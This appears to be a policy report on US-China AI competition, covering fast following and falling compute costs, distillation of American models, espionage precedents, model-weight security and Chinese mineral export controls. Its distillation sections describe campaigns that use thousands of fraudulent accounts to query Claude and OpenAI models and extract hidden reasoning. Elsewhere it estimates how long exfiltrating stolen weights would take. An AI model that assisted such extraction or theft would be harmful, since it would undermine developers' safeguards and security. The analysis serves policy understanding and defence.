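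Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot announced in July 2026, is a recent example of fast following. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, placed it near Anthropic's Claude Fable models. Moonshot had raised $2 billion in May, far less than the largest American companies spend.

### How much does a follower save?

Running AI gets cheaper very quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, September 2026) summarises Epoch AI's study of five tests in mathematics, science and games, which found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for $0.0004 a question.

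From 2023 to 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months. A follower with that lag would therefore have costs lower by a factor of 13^(7/12), or about 4.5, so work that cost the leader $1 million would cost it about $224,000.

The saving depends heavily on the rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects earlier estimates that run from about 3-fold a year to 1,000-fold. Roodman and Bye also found that costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, and more slowly later:

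| How fast the cost falls | Fall per year | Saving from arriving seven months late |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier estimate for a hard mathematics contest | 3.2-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Two years after a model first reaches the score | 4.7-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Epoch AI's average | 13-fold | 4.5-fold |
| Earlier estimate for an easier mathematics test | 24.5-fold | 6.5-fold |
| Just after a model first reaches the score | 75-fold | about 12-fold |

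Falling costs can make up for a shortage of chips. The main American cloud companies hold nearly six times as much compute as ChinaTalk thinks China can use. At 13-fold a year, the cost of running AI of a given quality falls that much in about eight months. So with equally efficient models, China could run AI of that quality on the same scale as those companies about eight months later.

These figures are for running a model, not for training one or doing the research behind it. They still matter for development because developers constantly run models to produce training data and to train them by trial and error. But no one has measured how much a follower saves by avoiding its rival's failed experiments, and that saving may be larger. Part of the early fall in cost may also come from companies dropping the premium they charge for a new ability once competitors appear. That drop helps a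 follower who buys answers more than one who builds a model.

The leader benefits from lower costs too. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) that open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because those companies' own models are also getting cheaper at every level of performance. A state that follows the leader can therefore match last year's best models cheaply without getting any closer to the current ones.

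### What distillation transfers

Distillation is a more direct way to copy. A developer sends questions to a strong model (the teacher), keeps the best answers, and trains its own model (the student) to produce similar ones. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run.

The method works because a student model would need many attempts to find good examples without help. Suppose it can solve a certain programming problem only once in 1,000 attempts. It would need about 1,000 attempts, and some way to check them, to produce one correct solution to learn from. A teacher that succeeds half the time produces one in about two attempts, and the student's developer can reuse that solution as often as it likes.

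Small sets of answers can be useful. In a 2024 experiment, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters investigation that describes this experiment and draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

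A student learns mainly the skills that its developer's questions cover. The developer does not get the teacher's weights, the numbers that make up the model, which a spy would have to steal. It also does not learn how the rival trained the teacher or what the rival will try next. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that heavy reliance on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

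The student model also gets less information from the teacher model than it could. In classic distillation, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next word. Companies that sell access to their models usually show only the words the model chose and hide much of its reasoning. That reasoning would be especially valuable to a follower because it contains the steps that lead to the answer.

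Distillation still takes a lot of compute because the student must already be a capable model, which requires training on an enormous amount of text. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Another 15 billion tokens of answers from American models would add only about a thousandth as much. Those answers can have an outsized effect because they come late in training and teach difficult skills, but they are useless without the earlier training.

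A student model often has to practise as well as copy. Some developers collect tasks from the teacher model instead of finished answers and let the student attempt each one many times, which takes chips. After training, the developer needs more chips to serve its customers. Distillation makes a limited supply of chips go further, but chip controls still hurt the companies that use it.

### The accusations of 2026

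According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese developers had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers used resellers that ran large networks of accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

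Computer Weekly reported that OpenAI had already complained to American lawmakers about DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride". OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from 30 September 2026, describes an attempt, begun in the first week of July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Downing (2026) reports in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* that the company logged 16,000 such requests from 4,000 accounts. OpenAI blamed people linked to Moonshot for part of the campaign but offered no hard evidence for that link, as Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

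The US government made the broadest accusation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory issued on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies considered distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They also called DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it left out the true cost of the data.

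China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Chinese officials had taken a similar position in talks with the US Commerce Department in July. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments.

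The Chinese defence is right about the technique, which is legal and which American companies also use. It is weaker on how Chinese companies got access to the models. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models, and Anthropic says developers used false accounts to reach a service it does not offer them. But breaking a company's terms of service is very different from stealing its secrets, and the American complaints often fail to distinguish the two.

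### How much does distillation explain?

One American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In November the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) similarly found that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models.

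The answer affects how well the chip controls seem to work. If Chinese companies caught up mostly through their own ideas, a shortage of chips has not held them back much. Anthropic argues that their progress depends in significant part on copying, and so does not show that the controls have failed. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it supports the controls and competes with the companies it accuses, but its detailed count of exchanges is good evidence that the copying took place.

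The evidence on what the copying achieved is much thinner. Kimi K3 scored close to the best American models on popular tests but did far worse in mathematics and in an independent British test of hacking ability. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* treats this uneven record as a possible sign of distillation, since a model trained on another model's answers learns mainly what its developer asks about. But a developer that concentrated on popular tests without copying would get similar results. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm that Moonshot had used distillation when a reporter asked him about K3.

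Dates also cast doubt on some of the claims. The campaign that OpenAI described began about two weeks before Moonshot announced K3, too late to explain most of the model's abilities. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model only in September 2025. This error is a reason not to rely on the advisory's details, though it does not undermine the whole document.

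Distillation has probably saved Chinese developers months of work on particular skills, especially programming and using software tools, but there is little public evidence that it is the main reason they have kept up. A successful crackdown on distillation would test this better, because developers that depend on answers from American models should then fall further behind.

### Can American companies stop it?

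The three agencies recommend that companies look for suspicious patterns of use, share their findings with each other, and subtly change the answers they give to suspected copiers. Anthropic already looks for large numbers of similar questions from coordinated accounts, and it has tightened the checks on the educational and start-up accounts that copiers often exploit.

Blocking accounts does little by itself. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its copying requests with those of ordinary customers. Altering the answers sent to suspected copiers could do more damage, because a copier may not notice that its training data has become worse. But a company that wrongly suspected an honest customer would give that customer bad answers.

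Indirect copying is harder to detect. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes developers buying records of other people's conversations with American models, and those people may have been genuine customers. The House committee also found that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models.

The United States can also punish copiers. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over stolen intellectual property in Chinese open models, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang called those models "excellent" and urged the government to let American firms use them. China has warned of countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models.

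Better safeguards may already have helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model, and Ahmed forecasts a nine-month American lead partly because of the crackdown. That lead would be only three months longer than the recent gap, so even a fairly successful crackdown would not stop China from following.

### Why copying may keep a laggard from attacking

A state that expects to catch up does not need to fight. In the running example, the laggard gets 2 from fighting, 1 from waiting, and 3 minus the cost of copying if it copies successfully.

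But the laggard cannot be sure that copying will work. Suppose trying to copy lowers its payoff by 0.2, and failure otherwise leaves it with the same 1 as waiting. With a 75 percent chance of success, copying is worth 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 − 0.2 = 2.3, which is better than fighting. With a 50 percent chance, copying is worth only 1.8, so the laggard attacks. With these numbers, the laggard does not attack as long as it thinks copying is more than 60 percent likely to succeed.

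A crackdown on copying could therefore make war more likely even if it protects the leader's technology. That would happen only near that tipping point, and the United States and China are probably far from it. If the laggard's losses from war were 3 instead of 2, it would gain nothing by fighting rather than waiting, and a nuclear war would bring far greater losses than that. There are good commercial and security reasons to stop the copying, as *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) and others advocate, but an American lead that looks impossible to follow would also give China more to fear.

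Copying also has an advantage over most other measures short of war, because a lagging state can do it quietly and without the leader's consent. Chinese developers can learn from a published paper without controlling a chokepoint or enlisting allies.

### What could leave followers behind?

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) argue that imitating military technology has become much harder as weapons have become more complex. Germany built battleships to match Britain's revolutionary HMS Dreadnought within a few years of its appearance in 1906. China found it far harder to match the American F-22 stealth fighter, even with access to foreign technology and cyber espionage. Modern weapons depend on many parts working together, and much of the knowledge needed to achieve this comes from the experience of engineers and factories and isn't written down.

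Their argument fits AI hardware very well. A Chinese company that obtained every drawing of an ASML lithography machine would still have to learn how to make and align its hundreds of thousands of parts. The argument fits AI models less well. A model is a file that a developer can copy perfectly, researchers publish many of the methods for training one, and Chinese developers have repeatedly come within months of the frontier. Turning a good model into military power could still be as difficult as Gilli and Gilli expect, because armed forces would have to connect it to weapons, sensors and trained people.

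Leading companies could also withhold their best models, since a follower cannot distil a model it cannot query. If copying takes six months from the day of release, a company that uses a new model internally for three months before selling it has a lead of nine months. The visible gap between American and Chinese products would then be smaller than the real one.

Withholding models has not always preserved a lead for long. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. By the end of September Anthropic was warning that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos in that ability (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). If so, the restriction gave defenders a head start of at most about five months. Z.AI had little opportunity to copy this skill from Mythos, so it probably relied on other models and its own work.

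Companies that withhold models also lose revenue they need to buy more chips. But if the best models became more valuable for AI research than as products, a company might keep them in-house to help build their successors.

The most serious danger for a follower is that by the time it has reproduced one model, the leader may have used that model to build two more. If the first state to reach AGI can turn a lead of a few months into a lasting advantage, the follower can't catch up by copying. A follower that believes this may decide to fight while it is only slightly behind, and its past success in catching up would do little to reassure it.

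### The leader's motive

Copying may reassure a lagging state but alarm the leader. A state that spends hundreds of billions of dollars on a breakthrough and expects its rival to match it six months later could conclude that only force will preserve its advantage. Burdette and Demelash considered preserving a monopoly the likelier motive for an attack, and easy copying would make a monopoly hard to preserve.

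The danger of attack is greatest if copying lets the rival overtake the leader. In the laggard's example, successful copying leaves the laggard with a strength of 0.3, down from 0.4 today, so the leader still gains from its discovery and has no reason to attack. The leader does have a reason if it expects the rival to copy the technology and then use it better, reducing the leader's own strength from 0.6 to 0.3. If copying raised the leader's estimate of the probability of this outcome from 50 to 80 percent, the value of waiting would fall from 4.5 to 3.6, below the value of fighting, which would still be 4.

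But easy copying also makes an attack less useful, because published methods and models that thousands of people have already downloaded would survive the bombing of data centres. If the rival could rebuild and copy its way back within half of the period at stake, the value of fighting to the leader would fall from 4 to 2.5, and the leader would do better to wait even at 80 percent.

A leader in this position has more reason to target what its rival cannot easily copy, such as chips and the machines that make them. It can also slow copying by guarding its models and the secrets behind them.

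## Is espionage an accepted substitute for fighting?

Chinese developers can learn a lot from published research and from using American models. But American companies keep secret the weights and training code of their best models and their plans for the next ones, so a rival that wants these has to spy. Governments spy themselves and punish spying by others when they can, but they have long treated it as a hostile act that does not justify a war.

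### The rules of peacetime spying

Almost every state outlaws spying against itself. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to More Than 16 Years for Spying*, an American court sentenced Jinchao Wei to 200 months in prison. A jury had convicted him of espionage after prosecutors accused him of selling defence information to a Chinese intelligence officer for $12,000.

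International law contains no general ban on peacetime spying. Particular methods can still be illegal, such as flying a military aircraft through another country's airspace or breaking into its embassy. Lawyers disagree about whether hacking a computer abroad violates sovereignty.

States usually respond to espionage in limited ways, arresting agents who lack diplomatic immunity and expelling those who have it. France expelled 47 Soviet officials in 1983, after the Farewell documents exposed Soviet technology theft. In 2010 the United States arrested ten Russian agents and exchanged them for four prisoners within two weeks. Sanctions are a newer response. The Treasury Department imposed them on Shanghai Heiying, a cybersecurity company that had employed hackers backed by China.

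One reason for this tolerance is that nearly every government spies, and a government that called spying an act of war would condemn its own agencies. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) note in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that intelligence officers need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI projects, because spying is their job even when the stakes are low. Spying is also easy to deny, which lets both governments avoid a public confrontation. And it usually destroys nothing, since the owner of a copied file still has the original.

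### Trade secrets and state secrets

The United States accepts spying for national security as normal but objects when a state steals secrets to help its companies. In 2015, after Chinese hackers took the records of about 22 million people from the US government's personnel office, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said one had to salute the Chinese for it. In 2014, American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies.

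In September 2015 President Obama and China's leader, Xi Jinping, announced that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking, or knowingly support such theft, to give its companies a competitive advantage. They did not promise to stop spying on each other's governments. The security company FireEye reported a sharp fall in Chinese intrusions the following year, but the fall had begun in 2014, so the agreement cannot explain all of it. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise.

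The distinction suits the United States, which has more trade secrets to lose. It is hard to apply in China, where the state owns many large companies, and AI makes it harder because one model can serve both office workers and military hackers. If Washington followed CNAS's advice and stole AGI technology from China, it might well be stealing from a company. Washington would call that theft a matter of national security, and Beijing could say the same about stealing an American model.

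### How much time did atomic spies save?

Soviet agents in the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the American design.

In 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that spying had advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, which implies that spying sped up the program by two or three years. Soviet scientists tested a lighter and more powerful design of their own in 1951, which supports his estimate.

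But spies could not supply uranium, and Holloway thought the shortage slowed the program more than anything else did. Chips are a similar constraint in AI.

### What East Germany gained and lost

Economists can measure industrial espionage much better in East Germany, because a database belonging to its spy agency, the Stasi, survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) found that without the spying, East Germany's total factor productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. Total factor productivity is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. If the East was a third as productive as the West, it would have been only 29 percent as productive without spies. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the total return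 at roughly 10 billion euros a year.

According to an earlier draft by Glitz and Meyersson (2017), the database holds 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from 1968 to 1989, each with its date, source and keywords. The keywords linked 151,627 of these pieces to 16 industries, and about two-thirds of those concerned computers and electronics. The database lists 2,968 informants, many of them mid-ranking engineers, and half of the informants supplied four pieces or fewer.

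For each industry, Glitz and Meyersson compared the information received over three years with the change in the productivity gap over the next three. They controlled for patents, the initial gap, and differences between industries and between years.

That comparison could still mislead in either direction. An inventive West German industry offers more secrets to steal but also pulls further ahead, which makes spying look less useful than it is. The Stasi might also have sent its agents to industries where it expected East Germany to catch up anyway, which would make spying look more useful than it is. So Glitz and Meyersson also looked at what happened after productive informants stopped reporting, perhaps because they had retired or lost their jobs. This method gave an effect more than twice as large, though the difference between the two estimates was not statistically significant. They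 also tested whether the Stasi's information predicted how 18 other countries' productivity changed relative to West Germany's, and found almost no link.

The evidence that spying helped is therefore good, but the size of the effect is less certain. In the draft's calculations, a productivity gap of 189 percent would have been only 6.3 percentage points wider without spying, a much smaller effect than in the published version.

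A few high-quality items provided most of the benefit, and the industries closest to West German technology gained the most. China's AI developers are only months behind, so they could use a stolen method better than most East German factories could.

More spying also led to significantly fewer patent applications at home. Meyersson, in remarks republished by OODA Loop, called espionage "a way to keep up" and not a strategy for leading the world. The historian Kristie Macrakis argues that it reached its limits when East Germany tried to make advanced memory chips. In 1986 the manufacturer Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit chip. The Stasi delivered both in 1988, but East Germany never became a competitive chipmaker.

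### What could a spy take from an AI company?

A thief gains most from stealing a model's weights. With them, the thief can run the model without training it, remove its safeguards and see the reasoning that companies hide from people who try to distil it. A model with 750 billion parameters takes up about 750 gigabytes if each parameter needs one byte. At 100 megabits a second, a thief could copy it in about 17 hours. If the company limited outgoing data to one megabit a second, the theft would take more than two months, and defenders would have more time to notice it.

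Code, hardware designs and methods help a rival train its own models, and researchers often carry the methods in their heads. Plans mainly help a rival know what to expect.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND identified 38 ways of attacking a model's weights and defined five levels of security:

| Security level | Attackers it should probably stop |
|---|---|
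| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on ordinary operations |
| 5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations |

Since then, a second RAND report has extended the levels to methods and design knowledge, which are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 draft, sets requirements for the top level. Companies have also tightened their security. In 2025, for example, Anthropic limited how fast data could leave its systems, although it did not design its protections to stop the most determined state attackers. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, developers still sometimes kept weights on researchers' laptops but would probably confine them to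 data centres.

Attackers have improved too, because AI models have become much better at hacking. In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja called security at most AI laboratories "remarkably lax". Hardly any company could reach level 5 quickly, since it would have to protect its buildings, hardware and staff as well as its software.

A stolen model would not make China America's equal in AI. The American developer would soon have a better one, and American companies have enough compute to run far more copies of the same model than Chinese companies could. China would benefit more lastingly if its developers used the model to speed up their own research.

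### The case of Linwei Ding

The best-known prosecution for AI theft concerned hardware and software for training models, not model weights. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied more than 2,000 confidential pages to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages covered Google's own AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company in China. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

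In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, a more serious crime that requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Courthouse News reported that Judge Vince Chhabria had earlier ruled that the government need not have sponsored the theft. But in August he overturned the espionage convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, or that Ding meant to give secrets to officials. Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application to a government talent program in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China match the world's best computing infrastructure.

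Ding's theft convictions stood. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that Chhabria sentenced him on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Wei's sentence for selling military secrets was almost 17 times as long. Ding is appealing.

The US government then turned to the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a sanctions law signed in January 2023. It covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from major thefts of trade secrets, and it does not require proof of a link to a foreign state. The State Department first used it in February 2026, against a Russian and two of his companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five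 Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), the department sanctioned Ding's company and four entities belonging to the Chinese investor MiraclePlus in October. Americans may no longer make significant investments in those five entities.

The American response fits the old custom of answering spies with courts and sanctions, but it is weak evidence of how the United States would react to a more serious theft. Although the plans Ding took were valuable, China would still have needed advanced factories and memory to build Google's chips in quantity, and nobody claimed that the plans would shift the balance of power.

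### Can spying calm a rival?

Spying can reassure a state that its rival is weaker than it feared. In 1961 American satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a few long-range missiles, not the hundreds that some officials had expected. But spying can also make a government more fearful. In the early 1980s Soviet leaders ordered the KGB to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack, and its officers sent home alarming reports that they themselves did not believe.

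Even perfect information could either prevent an attack or cause one. In the running example, the laggard gets 2 from fighting. Waiting gives it 4 if its strength stays at 0.4 and 1 if its strength falls to 0.1, so it attacks if it thinks the fall is more than two-thirds likely. Suppose it puts the chance of a fall at 75 percent. It would attack without spies, but spies who can discover the truth would lead it to hold back in the quarter of cases where the leader's project is failing. If it instead puts the chance at 20 percent, it would wait without spies, but spies would lead it to attack in the fifth of cases where the breakthrough is real.

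Governments today are probably closer to the second position, so better information might not prevent many wars now and could cause one if AGI were close. But Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states that cannot see a rival's progress may escalate too early because they fear a sudden breakthrough.

Stealing or otherwise copying the leader's technology should reduce a lagging country's incentive to attack more reliably than monitoring the leader does. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that China might see no need to attack if it could keep stealing American model weights well into an intelligence explosion, though he adds that a shortage of compute could leave it behind even with the same models. Hendrycks and Khoja think countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of stealing the best models or disrupting their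 development.

Better security could therefore make an attack more likely. Delaney lists deliberately not seeking level 5 security as an option for those who want rivals to be able to watch and restrain each other. But weak security would also help criminals and terrorists, and a leader that expected its rival to steal everything would have more reason to attack first. Agreed inspections, which Hendrycks and Khoja also favour, could show a rival how far a project had got without handing over the weights.

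### Would tolerance survive a decisive theft?

Atomic spying is the closest precedent, and the United States did not go to war over it. In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with papers that exposed some of the atomic spies. The Americans had the only atomic bombs for four more years but did not attack. Klaus Fuchs, the most important of the spies, confessed in January 1950, and Britain imprisoned him. That August US Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly proposed a preventive war, and the Truman administration disowned the idea.

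Soviet atomic espionage is an encouraging but imperfect precedent. American officials did not know in 1945 how much the spies had taken, expected the Soviet Union to need longer than it did, and understood the damage only after it had the bomb. They still had years between the first warning and the Soviet test, because the Soviet Union had to build an entire industry. A state that stole the weights of a decisive AI system could start using them within days if it had enough chips, so the leading state would have to decide how to respond quickly and with little evidence. An intruder able to copy a model might also be able to sabotage it, which would make the theft look more like an attack.

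The usual reasons for tolerating espionage would be weaker in such a case. The leader would still have its own copy, but it would have lost the monopoly that made the system valuable. Its government might regard the theft as a defeat rather than routine spying, and be less willing to accept a denial.

Yet force could not undo the theft of a model's weights, because the rival could hide copies in many places. An attack on data centres might stop the rival from running the model on a large scale, but would risk nuclear war. The leading state would be tempted to attack only if it discovered the theft early, believed the system was decisive and knew which data centres to hit. It would have much less to gain once the rival had put the model to work and spread it among its armed forces.

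## What economic retaliation can China use?

Copying and espionage help China keep up with American AI. China can also retaliate against American attempts to hold it back by raising tariffs, imposing sanctions on foreign companies and buying fewer American goods. Its strongest tool is control over minerals that foreign factories and armed forces use in small amounts and cannot easily get elsewhere.

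### Why these minerals give leverage

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which go into the strongest permanent magnets. Electric cars, wind turbines and missiles contain these magnets, and a little dysprosium or terbium keeps the magnets working at high temperatures. In 2024 China mined 60 percent of the world's supply of the rare earths used in magnets, refined 91 percent and made 94 percent of the magnets, according to the International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. In 2005 it made only about half of the magnets. Other countries have ore too, so China's advantage lies mainly in refining and magnet-making.

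China has an even stronger hold on gallium, producing 99 percent of the world's new supply, according to the US Geological Survey's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2026). Chips account for 74 percent of American gallium consumption, according to the agency's *Gallium Statistics and Information*. Gallium compounds are especially useful in radar and in the power electronics of data centres. Germanium is used in infrared lenses and optical fibre, antimony in ammunition and flame retardants, and graphite in batteries.

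A mineral embargo would harm American AI less than the chip controls harm Chinese AI. AI processors consist mostly of silicon, so Nvidia's suppliers could keep making them without gallium for some time. Carmakers and weapons manufacturers would suffer sooner.

Manufacturers use so little gallium and rare earths that they could easily pay more for them. The harm comes when they cannot get the material at any price and have to stop the production line. *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, a May 2026 CSIS analysis by Powers-Riggs, Hart and Funaiole, notes that the world uses less than 1,000 tonnes of gallium a year. A THAAD missile-defence battery needs about 77 kilograms, which would cost about $142,000 even at the record price of April 2026. Rare earths make up less than 1 percent of a car's value, and the IEA calculates that tripling their price would add 0.1 percent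 to the cost of the car.

### Why replacements take years

A refinery costs between 20 and 150 percent more to build outside the leading producing country, and about 50 percent more to run, according to the IEA. Investors also have to worry that China could relax its controls and bring prices down again. For one technique that improves magnets, only one company outside China sells the equipment, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price. Even if all current plans go ahead, magnet factories outside the leading producer will be able to use only a third of the rare earths mined outside that country in 2035.

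Gallium is a by-product, mainly of refining bauxite into alumina for aluminium, so companies cannot open a mine just for gallium. Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany stopped producing new gallium between 2013 and 2016, as Chinese industrial policy pushed competitors out of the market. Companies have announced projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea. Powers-Riggs, Hart and Funaiole do not expect the plants the US government is funding to reach full capacity before mid-2027.

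### How a licence can work like a ban

Under a licensing system, a Chinese exporter must ask the Commerce Ministry for permission and name the foreign customer and the intended use. Officials can approve the application, refuse it, ask for more documents or leave it unanswered. They can approve sales to a German carmaker while an American radar company waits, and they can speed up or slow down their reviews depending on how trade talks are going. The waiting company often cannot tell whether it has been refused or only delayed, and its government has no ban to protest.

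Licences also make it harder to prepare for a cut-off when they require a named end user, because traders who are stockpiling don't have one. USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2025) explains that China's gallium rules required every export to have a committed end use, which made it difficult to rebuild stocks abroad.

Gallium remained scarce even after China suspended its ban on sales to the United States in November 2025. China's exports of unwrought gallium fell 94 percent in 2025 and had not recovered by spring 2026. AXT, which makes gallium arsenide wafers in China, reported in early 2026 that it generally got permits for customers in Asia and Europe but had not yet received one for the United States.

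Powers-Riggs, Hart and Funaiole suggest four possible reasons: a backlog of applications, concern about military uses, a wish to favour Chinese manufacturers, and a wish to keep bargaining power. AXT's experience counts against a simple backlog, since officials were processing its other applications. The remaining three reasons could all apply, and outsiders cannot tell how much each matters.

### From licences to rules on foreign goods

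China required licences for gallium and germanium exports from August 2023, ten months after the first big American chip controls. On 3 December 2024, the day after the United States announced limits on high-bandwidth memory, China's Commerce Ministry issued notice No. 46, which banned exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to American military users. The ministry also told exporters to expect refusals for sales of gallium, germanium, antimony or superhard materials to any American buyer, and tightened reviews of graphite sales. Anyone in any country who passed such Chinese materials on to the United States in breach of the rules could face legal action.

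In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets containing them. The rules applied to buyers everywhere, so they also affected countries that had no part in the dispute.

The most ambitious rules came on 9 October 2025, less than two weeks after the United States expanded its blacklist. China added five more rare earths, processing equipment, battery materials and superhard materials to its export controls. It also claimed authority over foreign-made goods. A factory abroad would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value, and officials would have judged uses in advanced chips case by case.

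These rules resembled the American foreign direct product rules. China could not easily inspect a factory in Germany or Japan, but it could refuse to supply that factory again, much as the United States can cut off a chipmaker's supply of tools.

Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in South Korea on 30 October 2025. The following week, the Commerce Ministry suspended all six of the October announcements until 10 November 2026 (notice No. 70 of 2025). A separate notice suspended the near-ban on gallium and the related materials until 27 November 2026.

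As those dates approached, China extended both suspensions by two months. On 9 November 2026 the ministry extended the first suspension to 10 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 24 November it published a notice, dated 23 November, suspending the near-ban from 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027. The American suspension of the expanded blacklist also ends on 10 January, so either government could soon reimpose its measures from the October 2025 confrontation.

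### Which controls remain in force?

The White House said the 2025 truce amounted to the de facto removal of China's mineral controls since 2023. The Chinese notices suspended much less than that:

| Chinese measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium (2023) | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to American military users (December 2024) | In force |
| Near-ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for all American buyers, with stricter graphite reviews (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
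| Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets (April 2025) | In force |
| Controls on five more rare earths, battery materials, processing equipment and foreign-made goods (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the ban on exports to military users still applies. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that the ban also still applies to the seven rare earths, which include dysprosium and terbium.

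The military ban has mattered more since the United States went to war with Iran. Iranian strikes reportedly damaged or destroyed several THAAD systems, and the United States needs gallium to replace them. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant who is critical of the American chip controls, thinks Beijing is unlikely ever to license rare earths for American military use. He notes in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* that all American missile guidance systems contain rare-earth magnets. To this extent China is practising its own economic prevention by making it harder for a rival to build weapons.

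### What damage have the controls done?

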